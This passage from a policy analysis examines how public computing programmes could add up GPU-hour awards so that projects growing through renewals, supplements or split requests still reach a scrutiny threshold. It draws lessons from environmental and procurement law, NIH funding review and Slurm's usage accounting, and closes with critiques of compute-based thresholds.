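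The court also objected to thresholds based on size alone because a small project can do great harm in the wrong place. Planting trees on a living blanket bog, for example, destroys the bog. The court suggested different thresholds for different types of project or location. A computing programme could likewise set a lower threshold for hazardous subjects, as President Biden's 2023 order did for models trained on biological sequence data.

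### An extension and what it extends

England's planning law had a different gap because it used request-based review. Under regulations from 1999, a waste site larger than half a hectare needed screening, a preliminary check that decides whether a full environmental assessment is necessary. When a developer wanted to change or extend a site, the threshold applied to the change alone "and not to the development as changed or extended".

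The rule came before a judge because of the smell from a 2.1-hectare site near Bristol, where a company composted garden waste. Neighbours had complained many times. In 2006 the council let the company add paper and cardboard, use more lorries, and finish part of the process at a second site of less than half a hectare. The council did not screen these changes because the regulations did not appear to require it. Nobody had properly considered whether the original site needed an assessment, and it was too late to challenge the original permission.

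A local resident sued, and in *Baker, R (on the application of) v Bath and North East Somerset* (2009) the High Court ruled that the English regulations did not properly implement the European directive. An authority has to consider how a change affects the whole development, so all three new permissions had to be quashed.

The government's guidance had already acknowledged this problem with repeated small extensions: "Quantified thresholds cannot easily deal with this kind of 'incremental' development." It also gave the example of a slightly longer runway that lets larger aircraft land. A supplement of 5,000 GPU-hours could matter in the same way if it lets a team finish training a model.

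The government's lawyer objected that even the smallest modification would now need screening, which would add cost and delay. Thresholds exist partly to avoid such cost and delay. In a 2001 judgment, the Court of Appeal wanted to avoid "huge investigations into applications with only a minor impact", but recognised that officials may not know whether an impact is minor until they have investigated. The judge in Baker accepted that there would be a cost, but thought that significant changes would otherwise escape screening.

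Graham Paul and Sackman, in a review of the leading environmental cases of 2009, explain that once a development is over the threshold, any application to change or extend it needs screening. If a computing programme applied the same rule with a threshold of 50,000 GPU-hours, a project that had passed it would get a short check with every later request, even one for 500 GPU-hours. The burden would depend on how long each check took.

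English judges have not always taken this view. In another case under the 1999 regulations, reported in the Estates Gazette, the court held that an authority could consider only the application in front of it. If a developer deliberately split a project, the responsible minister could require an assessment. The judge in Baker found this safeguard weak because nobody had to tell the minister about the split or tell residents that they could do so. A computing programme that relies on staff to notice splitting has the same weakness if the staff do not see a project's earlier awards.

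The composting site was still operating in 2013, after the case had been won, according to Landmark Chambers' *R (Baker) v BANES (no.3) [2013] EWHC 946 (Admin)*. Its temporary permission had expired, and the company had failed to supply adequate information for an environmental assessment. A computing centre can enforce a limit more easily, because it can stop a project's jobs on the day the project reaches it.

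### Contract changes, one by one or added together

Article 72 of the EU's 2014 procurement directive (2014/24/EU) uses both ways of counting. Public authorities in the EU must normally advertise large contracts so that any company can compete for them. Without limits on later changes, an authority could avoid most of that competition by signing a small contract and then expanding it, so Article 72 sets such limits.

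For some changes, the authority needs a specific reason. The original contractor may have to do extra work that nobody else could take on without serious inconvenience or cost, or something may have happened that a careful authority could not have foreseen. Each of these changes can raise the price by up to 50% of the original contract's value. The directive forbids authorities from using a series of changes to get round its rules, but it sets no limit on the total increase.

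Smaller changes need no such reason. They must not alter the overall nature of the contract, and their value must stay below both the threshold at which EU advertising rules apply and 10% of the original contract value for goods and services, or 15% for building works. For these changes, the authority must add successive changes together and compare their net value (increases minus reductions) with the limits.

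The table applies both rules to a building contract worth €10 million.

| Changes | Rule | Total change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three increases of €4 million, each with an accepted reason | 50% for each change | €12 million (120%) | All three allowed |
| Three increases of €600,000, with no special reason | 15% for the net total | €1.8 million (18%) | Third increase not allowed |
| The same three increases and an earlier cut of €400,000 | 15% for the net total | €1.4 million (14%) | All allowed |

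The larger changes have the looser limit, but the authority has to justify each one and publish a notice, so competitors can object. For the smaller changes, the main safeguard is the limit on the amount, which would protect very little if the count started again each time.

Computing programmes could divide their awards in the same way. The first awards to add together would be CSC's small packages in Finland, which the system grants without a reviewer. The case for counting a supplement towards the total is weaker if someone has read a progress report and agreed that the team needs more time.

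### Contracts that gather just below a limit

When many officials split or undervalue contracts to avoid a stricter procedure, contracts pile up just below the threshold and unusually few fall just above it. Economists call this bunching.

Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, looked for bunching at new thresholds created by a Czech reform in July 2006. The reform allowed officials who expected a building contract to cost less than 20 million koruna (about $1 million) to limit bidding to five or more companies they chose. Previously, they had to let any company bid on such contracts.

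The data covered more than 45,000 purchases from 2005 to 2010, worth about $52 billion. Officials like round numbers, so some contracts would have had values near 20 million koruna even without the reform. Palguta and Pertold therefore used the pattern from before the reform as a baseline, which gave lower estimates of manipulation than assuming that contract values were spread smoothly.

They still found clear bunching below the new thresholds for construction and services, and less for goods. Among the manipulated contracts, the probability that a company with anonymous owners won tripled. That is a worrying sign in a country where, according to international comparisons, favouritism in public contracts was common.

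The officials may have stayed under the threshold without splitting contracts. The threshold applied to their own estimate of a contract's value, and companies could bid more than the estimate, so an official could simply write down a lower number. This would work less well for supercomputer time, because a team that asks for less than it needs will run out and have to request more.

Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, distinguish between reducing a contract's estimated value ("shifting") and dividing it into several contracts ("splitting"). They studied national contracts in Colombia from 2018 to March 2024. Colombian law requires an auction for contracts of every size, but the auctions become more complicated above each of two thresholds. An agency's thresholds depend on its annual budget, so two agencies of almost the same size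 can have quite different ones. By comparing such agencies, they could see how much of the bunching the thresholds caused.

Contracts bunched substantially below both thresholds. Agencies mainly reduced the value of their contracts at the lower threshold, while splitting contracts seemed more common at the upper one, which is ten times as high. Ivars and Olave Cruz explain this with a model in which every auction takes the agency some effort, so splitting is worthwhile only if each piece is fairly large.

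Around the lower threshold, the manipulation did almost no harm. The agencies paid less, and the manipulation did not affect the number of bids or how often the same companies won. In the model, shifting always benefits the public, but splitting does so only when the threshold is low.

Shifting could be useful in computing too. If a team trims its request from 52,000 GPU-hours to 49,000 to avoid peer review, other researchers can use the remaining 3,000. The model also suggests that splitting is most tempting on lightly reviewed routes with large awards. If so, EuroHPC JU's Fast Lane, which offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours, needs closer monitoring for splitting than UKRI's 10,000 GPU-hour Gateway route.

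### Extra review for well-funded scientists

Research grants are more like computing awards than building contracts are. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, has a threshold based on the total NIH funding an applicant already receives. After experts score an application, an advisory council at the relevant institute reviews it again. In 2012 NIH told the councils to look more closely if the lead researcher already received $1 million a year from NIH in direct costs, which exclude university overheads.

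The threshold for this review has been $2 million a year, including overheads, since February 2022, according to Boston University's *NIH Institute Funding Limitation Policies and Paylines*. NIH's *Leveraging Funding Policies Framework* still refers to the 2022 notice and describes the review as a way to identify researchers for whom more money is hard to justify when others need it.

The extra work was modest at first. An earlier version of the rule, with a threshold of $1.5 million including overheads, produced a list of about 70 grants for one round in 2012. The Scientist reported that the switch to $1 million in direct costs would add about 19 more.

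The National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke (NINDS) is stricter. NINDS (2024) lowered its threshold to $1.5 million a year including overheads, and most applicants above it have to score much better than others. For example, if the institute normally funded the top 15% of applications, theirs would have to rank in the top 7%. The threshold is not a cap, and the institute can make exceptions, such as for inherently expensive research.

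The exclusions from the institute's sum matter a great deal for projects that grow in small steps. The institute counts only active research grants, and only a researcher's own share of a joint grant. It doesn't count administrative supplements, one-year expansions of a grant, or grants running past their original end date without new money. A scientist with $1.4 million a year in grants and a $200,000 supplement would therefore stay below the threshold.

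It is also unclear whether the new application counts toward the threshold. The 2024 notice excludes it, but NINDS's page for applicants, *Special Council Review (SCR)*, applies the stricter standard to applications that would push a researcher over the threshold. Someone with $1.3 million a year who asked for another $400,000 would face the ordinary standard under the notice but the stricter one under the web page. A computing programme would have to decide whether to count the new request before it could apply a cumulative trigger.

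NIH adds up the annual funding from all the grants a researcher holds at one time, not the total over a career. A scientist who received $1.4 million a year for 20 years would collect $28 million without reaching the NINDS threshold. A similar rule at ACCESS might catch the researcher with three overlapping grants and a Discover project for each, but it would miss one who held the same grants one after another.

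### How far the comparison with computing goes

The procurement studies are a poor guide to how many computing teams would split their requests. A Czech official who valued a contract just under 20 million koruna usually had something to gain from the easier procedure. A computing team may also want to avoid a panel, but many teams ask for more time because their first results were good, and would do so even without a threshold.

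The environmental cases fit better because the damage in them does not depend on anyone's motives. The people who cleared fields in the Burren did not have to coordinate for the damage to add up. A model can also grow through a series of honest renewals, and its final capabilities do not depend on whether the team planned to avoid review.

But the comparison holds only if the effects of the awards accumulate. Fifty-nine cleared fields all damage the same landscape, and a team can likewise use six awards to train the same model. If it uses them for six unrelated analyses instead, there is no combined result to vet.

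The cost to the public adds up in either case, so NIH's approach is more useful for merit review. NIH treats a large total as a reason to ask whether the researcher should have the next grant, without assuming wrongdoing. Councils at NINDS, for example, look for work that is distinct from the researcher's other projects. A computing panel could apply the same test to a fourth renewal.

Ireland lost because the directive required an assessment of every project likely to have significant effects. Public computing programmes do not appear to have a comparable duty to review every large project. They can reasonably tolerate a loophole if few projects use it and the consequences are minor, so the number of such projects matters more to them than it did to the court.

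### How a programme could find out

Looking for bunching in compute awards would not work well, because many programmes grant fixed amounts. Every Gateway project gets 10,000 GPU-hours, so awards cluster at that figure whatever the applicants intend. A study would have to follow projects over time instead.

A project has passed the scrutiny threshold in small steps if its approved requests, including supplements and renewals, together reach the threshold but no single request does. The share of such projects among all those whose combined requests reach the threshold would show how often request-based review misses a large project. For example, if 40 projects reached a threshold of 50,000 GPU-hours and 10 of them had never made a single request that large, request-based review would have missed a quarter of the large projects.

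ACCESS probably has the data for such a study. XSEDE's *GET //v1/projects*, part of the documentation for the allocation software, includes a sample project record that lists each request's class, dates, amount allocated and amount used. Researchers would also have to link separate projects that continue the same work, and read some of the applications to distinguish splitting from growth due to ordinary success.

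They could also make a before-and-after comparison like the Czech one. XSEDE's limit of one allocation of each type ended in September 2022. If related projects just below the merit-review limit became much more common after that date, the new rules would be a likely cause. The comparison would need care because ACCESS changed its size classes at the same time and demand for GPUs was rising quickly.

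## What the accounting systems can and cannot add up

Computing centres record every job to count it against a project's allocation, so a programme that wants to keep running totals already has most of the data. These records make it easy to work out how much a project used on one machine this year. A total for the project's whole life is harder to calculate, because project numbers, units and machines change, and schedulers often reduce the usage figures they check against limits.

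### From the job to the programme

Suppose a member of the flood-forecasting team uses 40 GPU-hours by training a model on four GPUs for ten hours. The scheduler, the program that controls when and where each job runs, makes the first record. Many research supercomputers use a scheduler called Slurm. According to *sacctmgr*, part of the manual from Slurm's developer, SchedMD, Slurm stores usage under the login name, the account, the cluster (the machine) and sometimes the partition (a section of the machine, such as its GPU nodes). An account can stand for a single project.

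The scheduler sends the record to the centre's accounting database, which can cover several machines at one site. The centre then reports the job to the programme that awarded the time. According to ACCESS's *AMIE Documentation*, ACCESS sends each centre the details of new allocations and receives usage data back through a separate interface. The report format in XSEDE's *Usage API* includes the centre's own number for the project, which must match the number the centre gave the programme earlier so that the programme charges the right allocation.

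| Record | Person | Project | Machine | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Login name | Account | Cluster, sometimes partition | GPUs and time |
| Centre's report to the programme | Username at the centre | Centre's project number | Machine name | Nodes, times and charge |

The programme can look up the lead researcher and the grant in its own file on the project.

The centre's report has no field for the number or type of GPUs. The node count is a poor substitute where jobs share nodes, because a job that used one of a node's four GPUs counts the same as a job that used all four. A reader can usually infer GPU use from the charge, but not if the centre gives discounts. Slurm, for example, lets a centre multiply the usage of certain jobs by a factor, and a factor of 0 makes them free. A project's total compute should therefore come from the scheduler's job records, not from the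 charges.

Centres can also send refunds. If a hardware fault crashes a job, a refund is fair to the team, and it makes sense to subtract it from the total used for merit review. The job may still matter for security vetting, since it could have saved a partly trained model before it crashed. The programme can serve both purposes by storing refunds as separate entries and leaving the original job record unchanged. Administrators can also change the resources recorded for a finished job, according to SchedMD's *Release Notes for Slurm 25.11*, so a programme that relies on these records would benefit from a log of the changes.

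### Decay and resets in Slurm's usage limit

Slurm's GrpTRESMins setting looks like a ready-made cumulative trigger. According to SchedMD's *Resource Limits*, it limits the total minutes of a resource that an account's "past, present and future jobs" can use. For a limit of 50,000 GPU-hours, an administrator would enter 3 million GPU-minutes. When an account reaches its limit, Slurm stops its running GPU jobs and starts no new ones. A "safe" option avoids stopping jobs midway by starting only those that can finish within the limit.

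By default, however, the usage that Slurm compares with the limit shrinks over time. Slurm also uses these figures for fair sharing, in which groups that have recently used a lot of time wait longer in the queue. That penalty is meant to fade, so Slurm gradually reduces the recorded usage, a process known as decay. If a project used c GPU-hours d days ago, and the half-life is h days, Slurm now counts

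c × (1/2)^(d/h).

With a half-life of 30 days, 10,000 GPU-hours used 90 days ago count as 1,250, because they have halved three times. With the default half-life, which is 7 days according to SchedMD, they would count as less than 2.

A project's recorded use in Slurm can fall over time, which can surprise even experienced administrators. Gil (2022), in *GrpTRESMins and GrpTRESRaw usage*, asked a Slurm mailing list why a project's recorded use had fallen from 15,805 to 15,729 CPU-minutes in half an hour, although nobody had submitted another job. That fall corresponds to a half-life of about three days. Bjørn-Helge Mevik of the University of Oslo replied that Slurm was using the same figures for fair sharing and for the limit.

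Decay turns a limit on total use into something closer to a limit on the rate of use. A project that computes steadily will never reach a limit of L GPU-hours if its daily use stays below

L × 0.693 / h,

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. With a limit of 50,000 GPU-hours and a half-life of 30 days, this is 1,155 GPU-hours a day. The project could use about 420,000 GPU-hours every year without reaching the limit.

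Slurm can also reset all recorded usage to zero at regular intervals, from daily to yearly. This is off by default, but SchedMD instructs administrators to turn it on if they turn off decay for the whole machine. The count would then last a year at most.

Administrators can instead turn off decay for particular projects by setting the NoDecay flag on a "quality of service" (QOS), a category of jobs with its own limits and priority. One participant in the mailing-list discussion, Miguel Oliveira, gave every project its own QOS with this flag, which kept each project's total intact while the figures for fair sharing continued to decay. But each job can belong to only one QOS, so the project's total excludes any job that a team member runs under a different one, such as a QOS for quick tests.

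A newer setting, TresDecayHalfLife, solves that problem by letting an administrator set the half-life of an account's GPU usage to 0, which here means the usage never decays. Fair sharing still works as before. Neither this setting nor NoDecay prevents a periodic reset, so that has to stay off as well.

The table shows what Slurm would count for the flood-forecasting project at the end of month 27 under different settings. It assumes that the project started on 1 January, kept the same account, and used its time evenly between the steps described earlier, and that each month has 30 days.

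| Setting | GPU-hours counted |
|---|---|
| Half-life of 7 days (the default) | About 1,600 |
| Half-life of 30 days | About 6,700 |
| No decay, but a reset every January | 14,000 |
| No decay and no reset | 52,000 |

Turning off decay partway through a project does not restore usage that has already decayed. An administrator cannot enter the correct total either, because Slurm can only reset an account's recorded usage to zero.

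The centre's database is a better source for a lifetime total, because decay does not affect the job records. Slurm also stores summaries of use by account and user. A centre may delete old records to save space, and Slurm does not archive them first unless the centre configures it to. The two have separate deletion dates, so a centre could delete the detailed job records after a few years and keep the much smaller summaries for as long as a project might continue.

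### New project numbers and new employers

If the flood-forecasting project had received a new account with its renewal in month 15, that account would have started at zero, and the 14,000 GPU-hours already used would have stayed under the old one. At CSC in Finland, a team that runs out of billing units has 60 days to apply for more. If the balance is still negative after that, CSC closes the project, according to CSC's *Billing*. A team that wanted to continue would then presumably need a new project.

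The simplest fix is to add a field to the application form for the previous project's number. Centres can also link the projects in the scheduler. Slurm lets administrators arrange accounts in a hierarchy, and a limit on a parent account covers all the accounts below it. A centre could create a parent account for the flood-forecasting work at the start and add an account below it for each award. Without a parent account, it could subtract earlier use from the project's lifetime limit to set the new account's limit. A project that had used 14,000 of its 50,000 GPU-hours would get a limit of 36,000.

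Some systems let one project hold a series of awards. On the New England Research Cloud (NERC), for example, lead researchers can request new allocations and renew old ones within the same project. But they can also divide their work between several projects, according to NERC's *Add A Project*, so the total under one project number may be incomplete even if that number never changes.

Counting compute by lead researcher seemed the best starting point for most public programmes. It avoids some of these problems but needs a reliable way to identify people. A researcher may have a different username at every centre. A researcher who moves to another university can keep their history together by updating their existing ACCESS profile, but registering again would split it in two.

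A programme can fix this by storing a permanent identifier such as an ORCID iD, a free number that researchers keep throughout their careers. It would also need a dated list of the usernames, institutions and projects linked to each identifier. The dates matter because a project may stay behind under a new leader when its first leader moves. Computing time used before the move should count towards the first leader's total, and time used afterwards towards the new leader's.

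### New units and new programmes

A change of units can make a project's total meaningless even if the project number stays the same. From 1994 until October 2025, for example, CSC used one kind of billing unit for everything from GPU jobs to data storage. CSC's *Mapping out the future of billing units* explains that this made it hard to predict which services would run short, so CSC now keeps separate units.

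On 1 October, CSC converted each project's unspent units into the new kinds, based on how the project had used its earlier units. CSC's *Billing unit renewal schedule and changes* gives the example of a project that had run only GPU jobs and should not end up with cloud units it could not use. This sensibly protected people's work, but a running total depends on the units already spent. A project that had spent 100,000 old units might have used them all on GPUs, or hardly used a GPU at all.

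CSC's Puhti supercomputer has both GPUs and ordinary processors, so knowing that a project used Puhti is not enough to work out its GPU use. To correct the total, CSC would have to calculate the GPU-hours for each job from the old job records. It could then convert the GPU units spent since October 2025 back into hours and add the two figures. Adding up awards would be easier but much less accurate, because awards include units that projects have not spent. Shortly before the change, projects held enough unspent units to cover almost a year and a half of use across all CSC's research services.

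When ACCESS replaced XSEDE in September 2022, both the size classes and the units changed. XSEDE had awarded time in each machine's own units, while ACCESS introduced credits. A total that spans both programmes therefore needs a list matching old project numbers to new ones and a conversion rate for every machine. Some machines were retired before credits existed, so someone would have to choose their rates. The old size class matters less because it shows how closely the programme reviewed the project, not how much computing the project used.

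The job records survived that change, since White and colleagues could study ten years of use across both programmes. The same problem may return when ACCESS's funding ends in 2027. Its successor can continue the totals if ACCESS hands over its project numbers, job records and conversion rates together. If only the current balances are passed on, most of the history will be very hard to rebuild.

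### GPU-hours on different machines

GPU-hours are not a stable unit of compute because newer GPUs do much more work in an hour. At 16-bit precision, Nvidia's H100 has 3.17 times the peak speed of its predecessor, the A100. If a project used 30,000 GPU-hours on A100s and then 30,000 on H100s, the H100 hours would provide 3.17 times as much peak 16-bit compute as the A100 hours.

| Unit | Running total |
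|---|---|
| GPU-hours, whatever the model | 60,000 |
| H100-hours | About 39,500 |
| A100-hours | About 125,000 |

With a threshold of 50,000, the project would trigger a review if the programme counted plain GPU-hours or A100-hours, but not if it counted H100-hours. A programme that expects to replace its machines therefore has to specify which GPU its threshold refers to.

A centre can add up hours from different GPU models if it stores the model with each job's hours and converts the hours using a published table, much as Canada does with its "reference GPU units". Slurm can record each model separately, but only if the centre configures it to. SchedMD recommends tracking both the general GPU category and the specific models, because if Slurm tracks only specific models, it does not account for requests that don't name one.

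No single conversion suits every project. Peak speed is a reasonable guide for training large AI models, but software that spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory may speed up much less on an H100 than peak speed suggests. A programme that needs to compare its totals with legal thresholds can convert to FLOP with the formula given earlier. Programmes should also keep the original hours so that they can recalculate old totals if they later adopt a better conversion.

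### What programmes can already show

Programmes already show lead researchers quite detailed figures. On ACCESS's website, they can see each user's usage of a machine over several time periods. CSC's customer portal lists who used a project's billing units, when, and on which service. At Oliveira's centre, a short script shows each project's limit, usage and remaining time, with separate figures for GPUs and CPUs. Staff could produce similar reports for reviewers without collecting new data.

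The figures are less complete for some services. CSC cannot link storage use to a person, so it reports that use under "other" or "system". Some machines in ACCESS do not charge for time, so a total in credits would leave out their use, though ACCESS asks researchers who renew Maximize projects to explain how they used those machines. Science gateways are websites that let other people use a project's computing time. If a gateway runs everyone's jobs under one username, the scheduler's record identifies the gateway but not the person.

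A project's total may also cover less of a person's or team's work than it once did. Over ten years, CSC's academic projects increased from 1,300 to 4,500, while its users only doubled, from about 6,000 to more than 12,000. The number of users per project therefore fell from about 4.6 to 2.7. Teams may have become smaller, or people may belong to more projects. In the second case, each project's total would miss more of what a person or team was doing.

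The biggest gap in the accounting records is the purpose of each job. Slurm partly fills this gap with the workload characterization key, a label for grouping work from different accounts. The three chemistry projects described earlier could all have put the same label on jobs that trained their shared model. If they used the same centre, its database could then have added up the 60,000 GPU-hours. A centre can control who uses each label, but it cannot easily tell whether a team has labelled a job correctly.

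### Time on other machines

A programme's total, like a cloud provider's, covers only its own machines. By month 21, the flood-forecasting team had used 24,000 GPU-hours from the national programme. If it had also used 30,000 on its university's cluster, its full total would have been 54,000, but neither the programme nor the university would have seen a figure above 50,000.

Sharing records between centres can close part of this gap. XDMoD, software developed mainly at the University at Buffalo, collects job records from the US national machines in one database. Staff can break down use by person, lead researcher, subject or machine without asking each centre for a separate report. Universities can install a free version, Open XDMoD, for their own clusters. Open XDMoD also lets several centres copy their records to a shared hub, so a group of universities could see their combined use.

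A hub can add up a researcher's use across universities only after someone links that person's usernames, such as "asmith" at one and "smith2" at another. The projects need a similar link.

EGI, a federation of European computing centres, has tried to deal with this through its usage records. The format in EGI's *Cloud Accounting* has fields for the centre, local username and local group, and also for a global name taken from the user's digital certificate. The global name makes it possible to add up one person's use at several centres. However, certificate names often include the person's employer, so the use of someone who changes jobs can still be recorded under two names.

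Shared systems also have to avoid counting the same job twice, since a national machine might send its records to both ACCESS and a regional hub. XSEDE's format gives each job a record number, which can be combined with the machine's name to find duplicates. PERSEUS, a project database from Paderborn University in Germany, compares the project, machine, user, dates and several other details. If they all match an earlier entry, it replaces that entry instead of adding a second one, according to PERSEUS's *Report resource usage*.

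Even a well-designed hub covers only the centres that join it. A public programme could require its own centres to take part, and could ask the same of universities whose researchers want national computing time. It would have more trouble getting records from commercial clouds or from machines in other countries. For those, it would probably have to ask applicants to declare their use and support this with bills or usage reports.

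## Which trigger catches which project, and at what cost

A programme that can add up a project's use still has to decide what to compare with its scrutiny threshold: the latest request, everything the project has ever used, or only its recent use. Five invented cases show how this choice affects which projects face scrutiny. Each project uses between 60,000 and 80,000 GPU-hours in total, and the threshold is 50,000.

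The single request is for 60,000 GPU-hours over 12 months. The four-award project receives 15,000 every three months for a year. The slow project receives 8,000 a year for ten years. The doubling project receives yearly awards of 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000. The sister projects are three projects of 20,000 each, which one lead researcher runs at the same time for a year. Every team uses all its GPU-hours at a steady rate, and none of the lead researchers has any other projects.

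### Five projects under four rules

The table shows when each rule would start a review. The last two columns use a trailing window, which counts only the most recent 12 months.

| Case | Request size | Lifetime total per project | 12-month window per project | 12-month window per lead researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | Before it starts | End of month 10 | End of month 10 | End of month 10 |
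| Four-award project | Never | End of month 10 | End of month 10 | End of month 10 |
| Slow project | Never | 3 months into year 7 | Never | Never |
| Doubling project | Never | 4½ months into year 4 | Never | Never |
| Sister projects | Never | Never | Never | End of month 10 |

The single request, the four-award project and the sister projects all use 5,000 GPU-hours a month for a year. They take the same machine time from other researchers and differ only in paperwork, but request-based review catches only the single request.

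The lifetime total catches every project except the sister projects. It catches the slow project in its seventh year, which may be a false alarm. If the team trains a new model from scratch each year, no model has had more than 8,000 GPU-hours of training, and security vetting would probably find little of interest. If the team has kept training the same model, that model has now had 50,000 GPU-hours.

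The 12-month windows don't catch the slow project, but they also miss the doubling project, whose largest year is 40,000. If the doubling project doubled again, its next request would be for 80,000 and request-based review would catch it, but by then it would already have used 75,000. A 24-month window would catch it eight months into its fourth year, and would still not catch the slow project, which never uses more than 16,000 in two years.

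Whatever the length of the window, a team can avoid review by spacing out its awards. If the four-award project took an award every four months instead of every three, it would use 45,000 GPU-hours a year. At that rate, it could use 450,000 GPU-hours over ten years without a review.

Only the count by lead researcher catches the sister projects. A lifetime total for each lead researcher would catch all five cases, but because it would cover a whole career, it would eventually catch many senior people. A 12-month count would affect fewer. Cobb (2026), in *Washington Update*, reports an NIH estimate that 10.7% of its lead researchers hold three or more grants at once, and 1.2% hold five or more. If computing projects follow a similar pattern, a count by lead researcher would combine three or more projects for about one person in ten.

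### Reviewing before the compute is gone

A consumption-based trigger starts a review late. For the single request, the lifetime total would start one when only 10,000 GPU-hours were left to decide about.

Early warnings like those in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* would help, but a research programme has an easier option, because a team has to say how much it wants next. The programme can add that request, r, to everything the project has consumed so far. A review then starts when

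c1 + c2 + … + cn + r ≥ T.

This combined rule catches the four-award project at its fourth request, in month 9, because that request would raise its total from 45,000 to 60,000. It catches the doubling project at the start of year 4, before the programme grants any of the last 40,000. The slow project gets its review at the start of year 7, when its total would rise from 48,000 to 56,000.

The rule fails if a team still has a lot of unspent time. Suppose a programme applies it to lead researchers, and the leader of the sister projects submits all three requests on the same morning. Nobody has used anything yet, so each request counts as 20,000. The programme therefore also has to add b, the unspent balance of the awards it has already made:

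c1 + c2 + … + cn + b + r ≥ T.

If the programme handles the three requests in turn, they now count as 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000, and the third starts a review.

A team can still delay a review by trimming a request. The four-award team could ask for 4,900 GPU-hours in month 9 instead of 15,000, bringing its total to 49,900. After that, a request for even 100 more would start a review. Under request-based review, a team can stay below the threshold indefinitely by trimming every request.

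The neurological institute at NIH, NINDS, has tried counting with and without the pending request. Before the 2024 notice that excluded the pending application and set the threshold at $1.5 million a year, NINDS included the application and used a threshold of $2 million. A scientist who had $1.3 million and applied for $800,000 would have faced the stricter standard under the old rule but not under the new one. For a scientist who had $1.6 million and applied for $300,000, it was the other way round. (NINDS rescinded the 2024 policy in March 2026, according to the related notices listed with NIH (2012), the original policy.)

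If the maximum award is small, a programme can reasonably lower its review threshold instead of counting the requested hours toward a project's total. For example, a programme that never awards more than 15,000 GPU-hours at a time could review every team that has used 35,000 and wants more. No project could then pass 50,000 without a review, as long as teams finished one award before requesting the next.

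### Counting from the last full review

Once a project's lifetime total passes the threshold, the combined rule triggers a review at every later request, however small. The slow project would have a review every year from year 7 to year 10. A programme with 100 such projects that all began together would have no reviews for six years and then 100 a year.

The programme can avoid this by counting only the compute that it granted without a full review. Let s be the amount that the project has used, or still has available, from awards of this kind since its last full review. A new review starts when

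s + r ≥ T.

The slow project would have its first full review in year 7 and, if it continued, its second in year 14. With 100 slow projects at different stages, about 14 would need a full review each year. The count must exclude the amount that reviewers approve. Otherwise a team that had just passed a review for 60,000 GPU-hours would face another when it requested 1,000 more.

| Case | Lifetime total plus request, per project | Since last full review plus request, per project | Last 12 months plus request, per lead researcher |
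|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | Before it starts | Before it starts | Before it starts |
| Four-award project | Fourth request, month 9 | Fourth request, month 9 | Fourth request, month 9 |
| Slow project | Start of years 7, 8, 9 and 10 | Start of year 7 | Never |
| Doubling project | Start of year 4 | Start of year 4 | Start of year 4 |
| Sister projects | Never | Never | Third request |

The last column, which includes unspent awards, catches every case except the slow project. It catches the doubling project because it adds a year of past use to a year of planned use, for a total of 60,000 GPU-hours. It also raises false alarms for some steady users. A project using 25,000 GPU-hours a year would reach the threshold at every renewal, although it never used more than that in any 12 months.

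The AI company Anthropic used to require a comprehensive assessment of any of its models that was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* defined this as an improvement equivalent to at least four times the training compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic counted those improvements in months because it had no good way to measure their effect. A computing programme could also set a maximum time between reviews, to allow for changes that GPU-hours do not reflect.

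Anthropic rewrote the policy completely in February. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) relies on published risk reports and on arguments that the models are safe.

Counting from the last review can hide long-term growth. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found an example in the Defense Department's reports on the F/A-22 fighter. The department reported that the cost per aircraft had fallen by 0.33% in the four months since it last reset the baseline, but not that the cost had risen by 72% over 143 months.

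Congress later added a second test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*. The most serious breach now occurs if a weapon programme's cost rises 25% above its current baseline or 50% above its original one. If the cost rose by 24%, the department reset the baseline, and the cost rose by another 24%, neither increase would exceed the first limit, but together they would come to about 54% and exceed the second.

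A computing programme could likewise add a higher threshold for the lifetime total, such as 200,000 GPU-hours, at which reviewers would look at the project's whole history. It would also need a strict definition of a full review, because if a staff member's quick eligibility check reset s to zero, s would never reach its threshold in the four-award project.

### The case against adding up compute

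Sceptics can accept this arithmetic and still think the programme is measuring the wrong thing. A lifetime total grows with a project's age, whether or not the work becomes more dangerous. A project that used only 2,000 GPU-hours a year would reach 50,000 after 25 years. Reviewers would spend more and more of their time on old, stable projects, which the programme probably knows best, while a new team could do something hazardous with 5,000 GPU-hours and attract no attention.

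Compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do, argues the research group Epoch AI in an article written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99% of training compute, and more pre-training consistently produced stronger models. Developers now get large gains from other methods. OpenAI's o1 model was probably GPT-4o with additional training in reasoning, which likely took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. With that training and more time spent on each answer, o1 scored 77% on a difficult science test, compared with GPT-4o's 48%. Epoch AI estimates that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

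Two projects with the same total compute can produce very different models. Developers can use distillation to copy much of a large model's ability into a small one. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, a small language model kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Access to tools such as web search can improve a finished model without further training.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at a factor of 3, a model that takes 50,000 GPU-hours today would take about 5,600 in two years on the same hardware.

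Changing the threshold does not solve the problem, as Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold applies to more and more small developers. If the government raises it to spare them, it misses the small but capable models that better methods make possible. A published threshold also gives people who want to avoid checks "precise instructions" for doing so, because they can divide a training run between data centres. (Ball noted that this was still technically difficult and might never work between companies.)

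Supporters of thresholds also disagree on where to put them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Three of them set a level at which training would need a licence or monitoring, ranging from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP. That is 7,000 to 7 million GPU-hours on the H100 assumptions used earlier. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the drafters of the EU's code of practice assumed that its systemic-risk rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the EU's threshold for systemic risk might soon stop working as intended.

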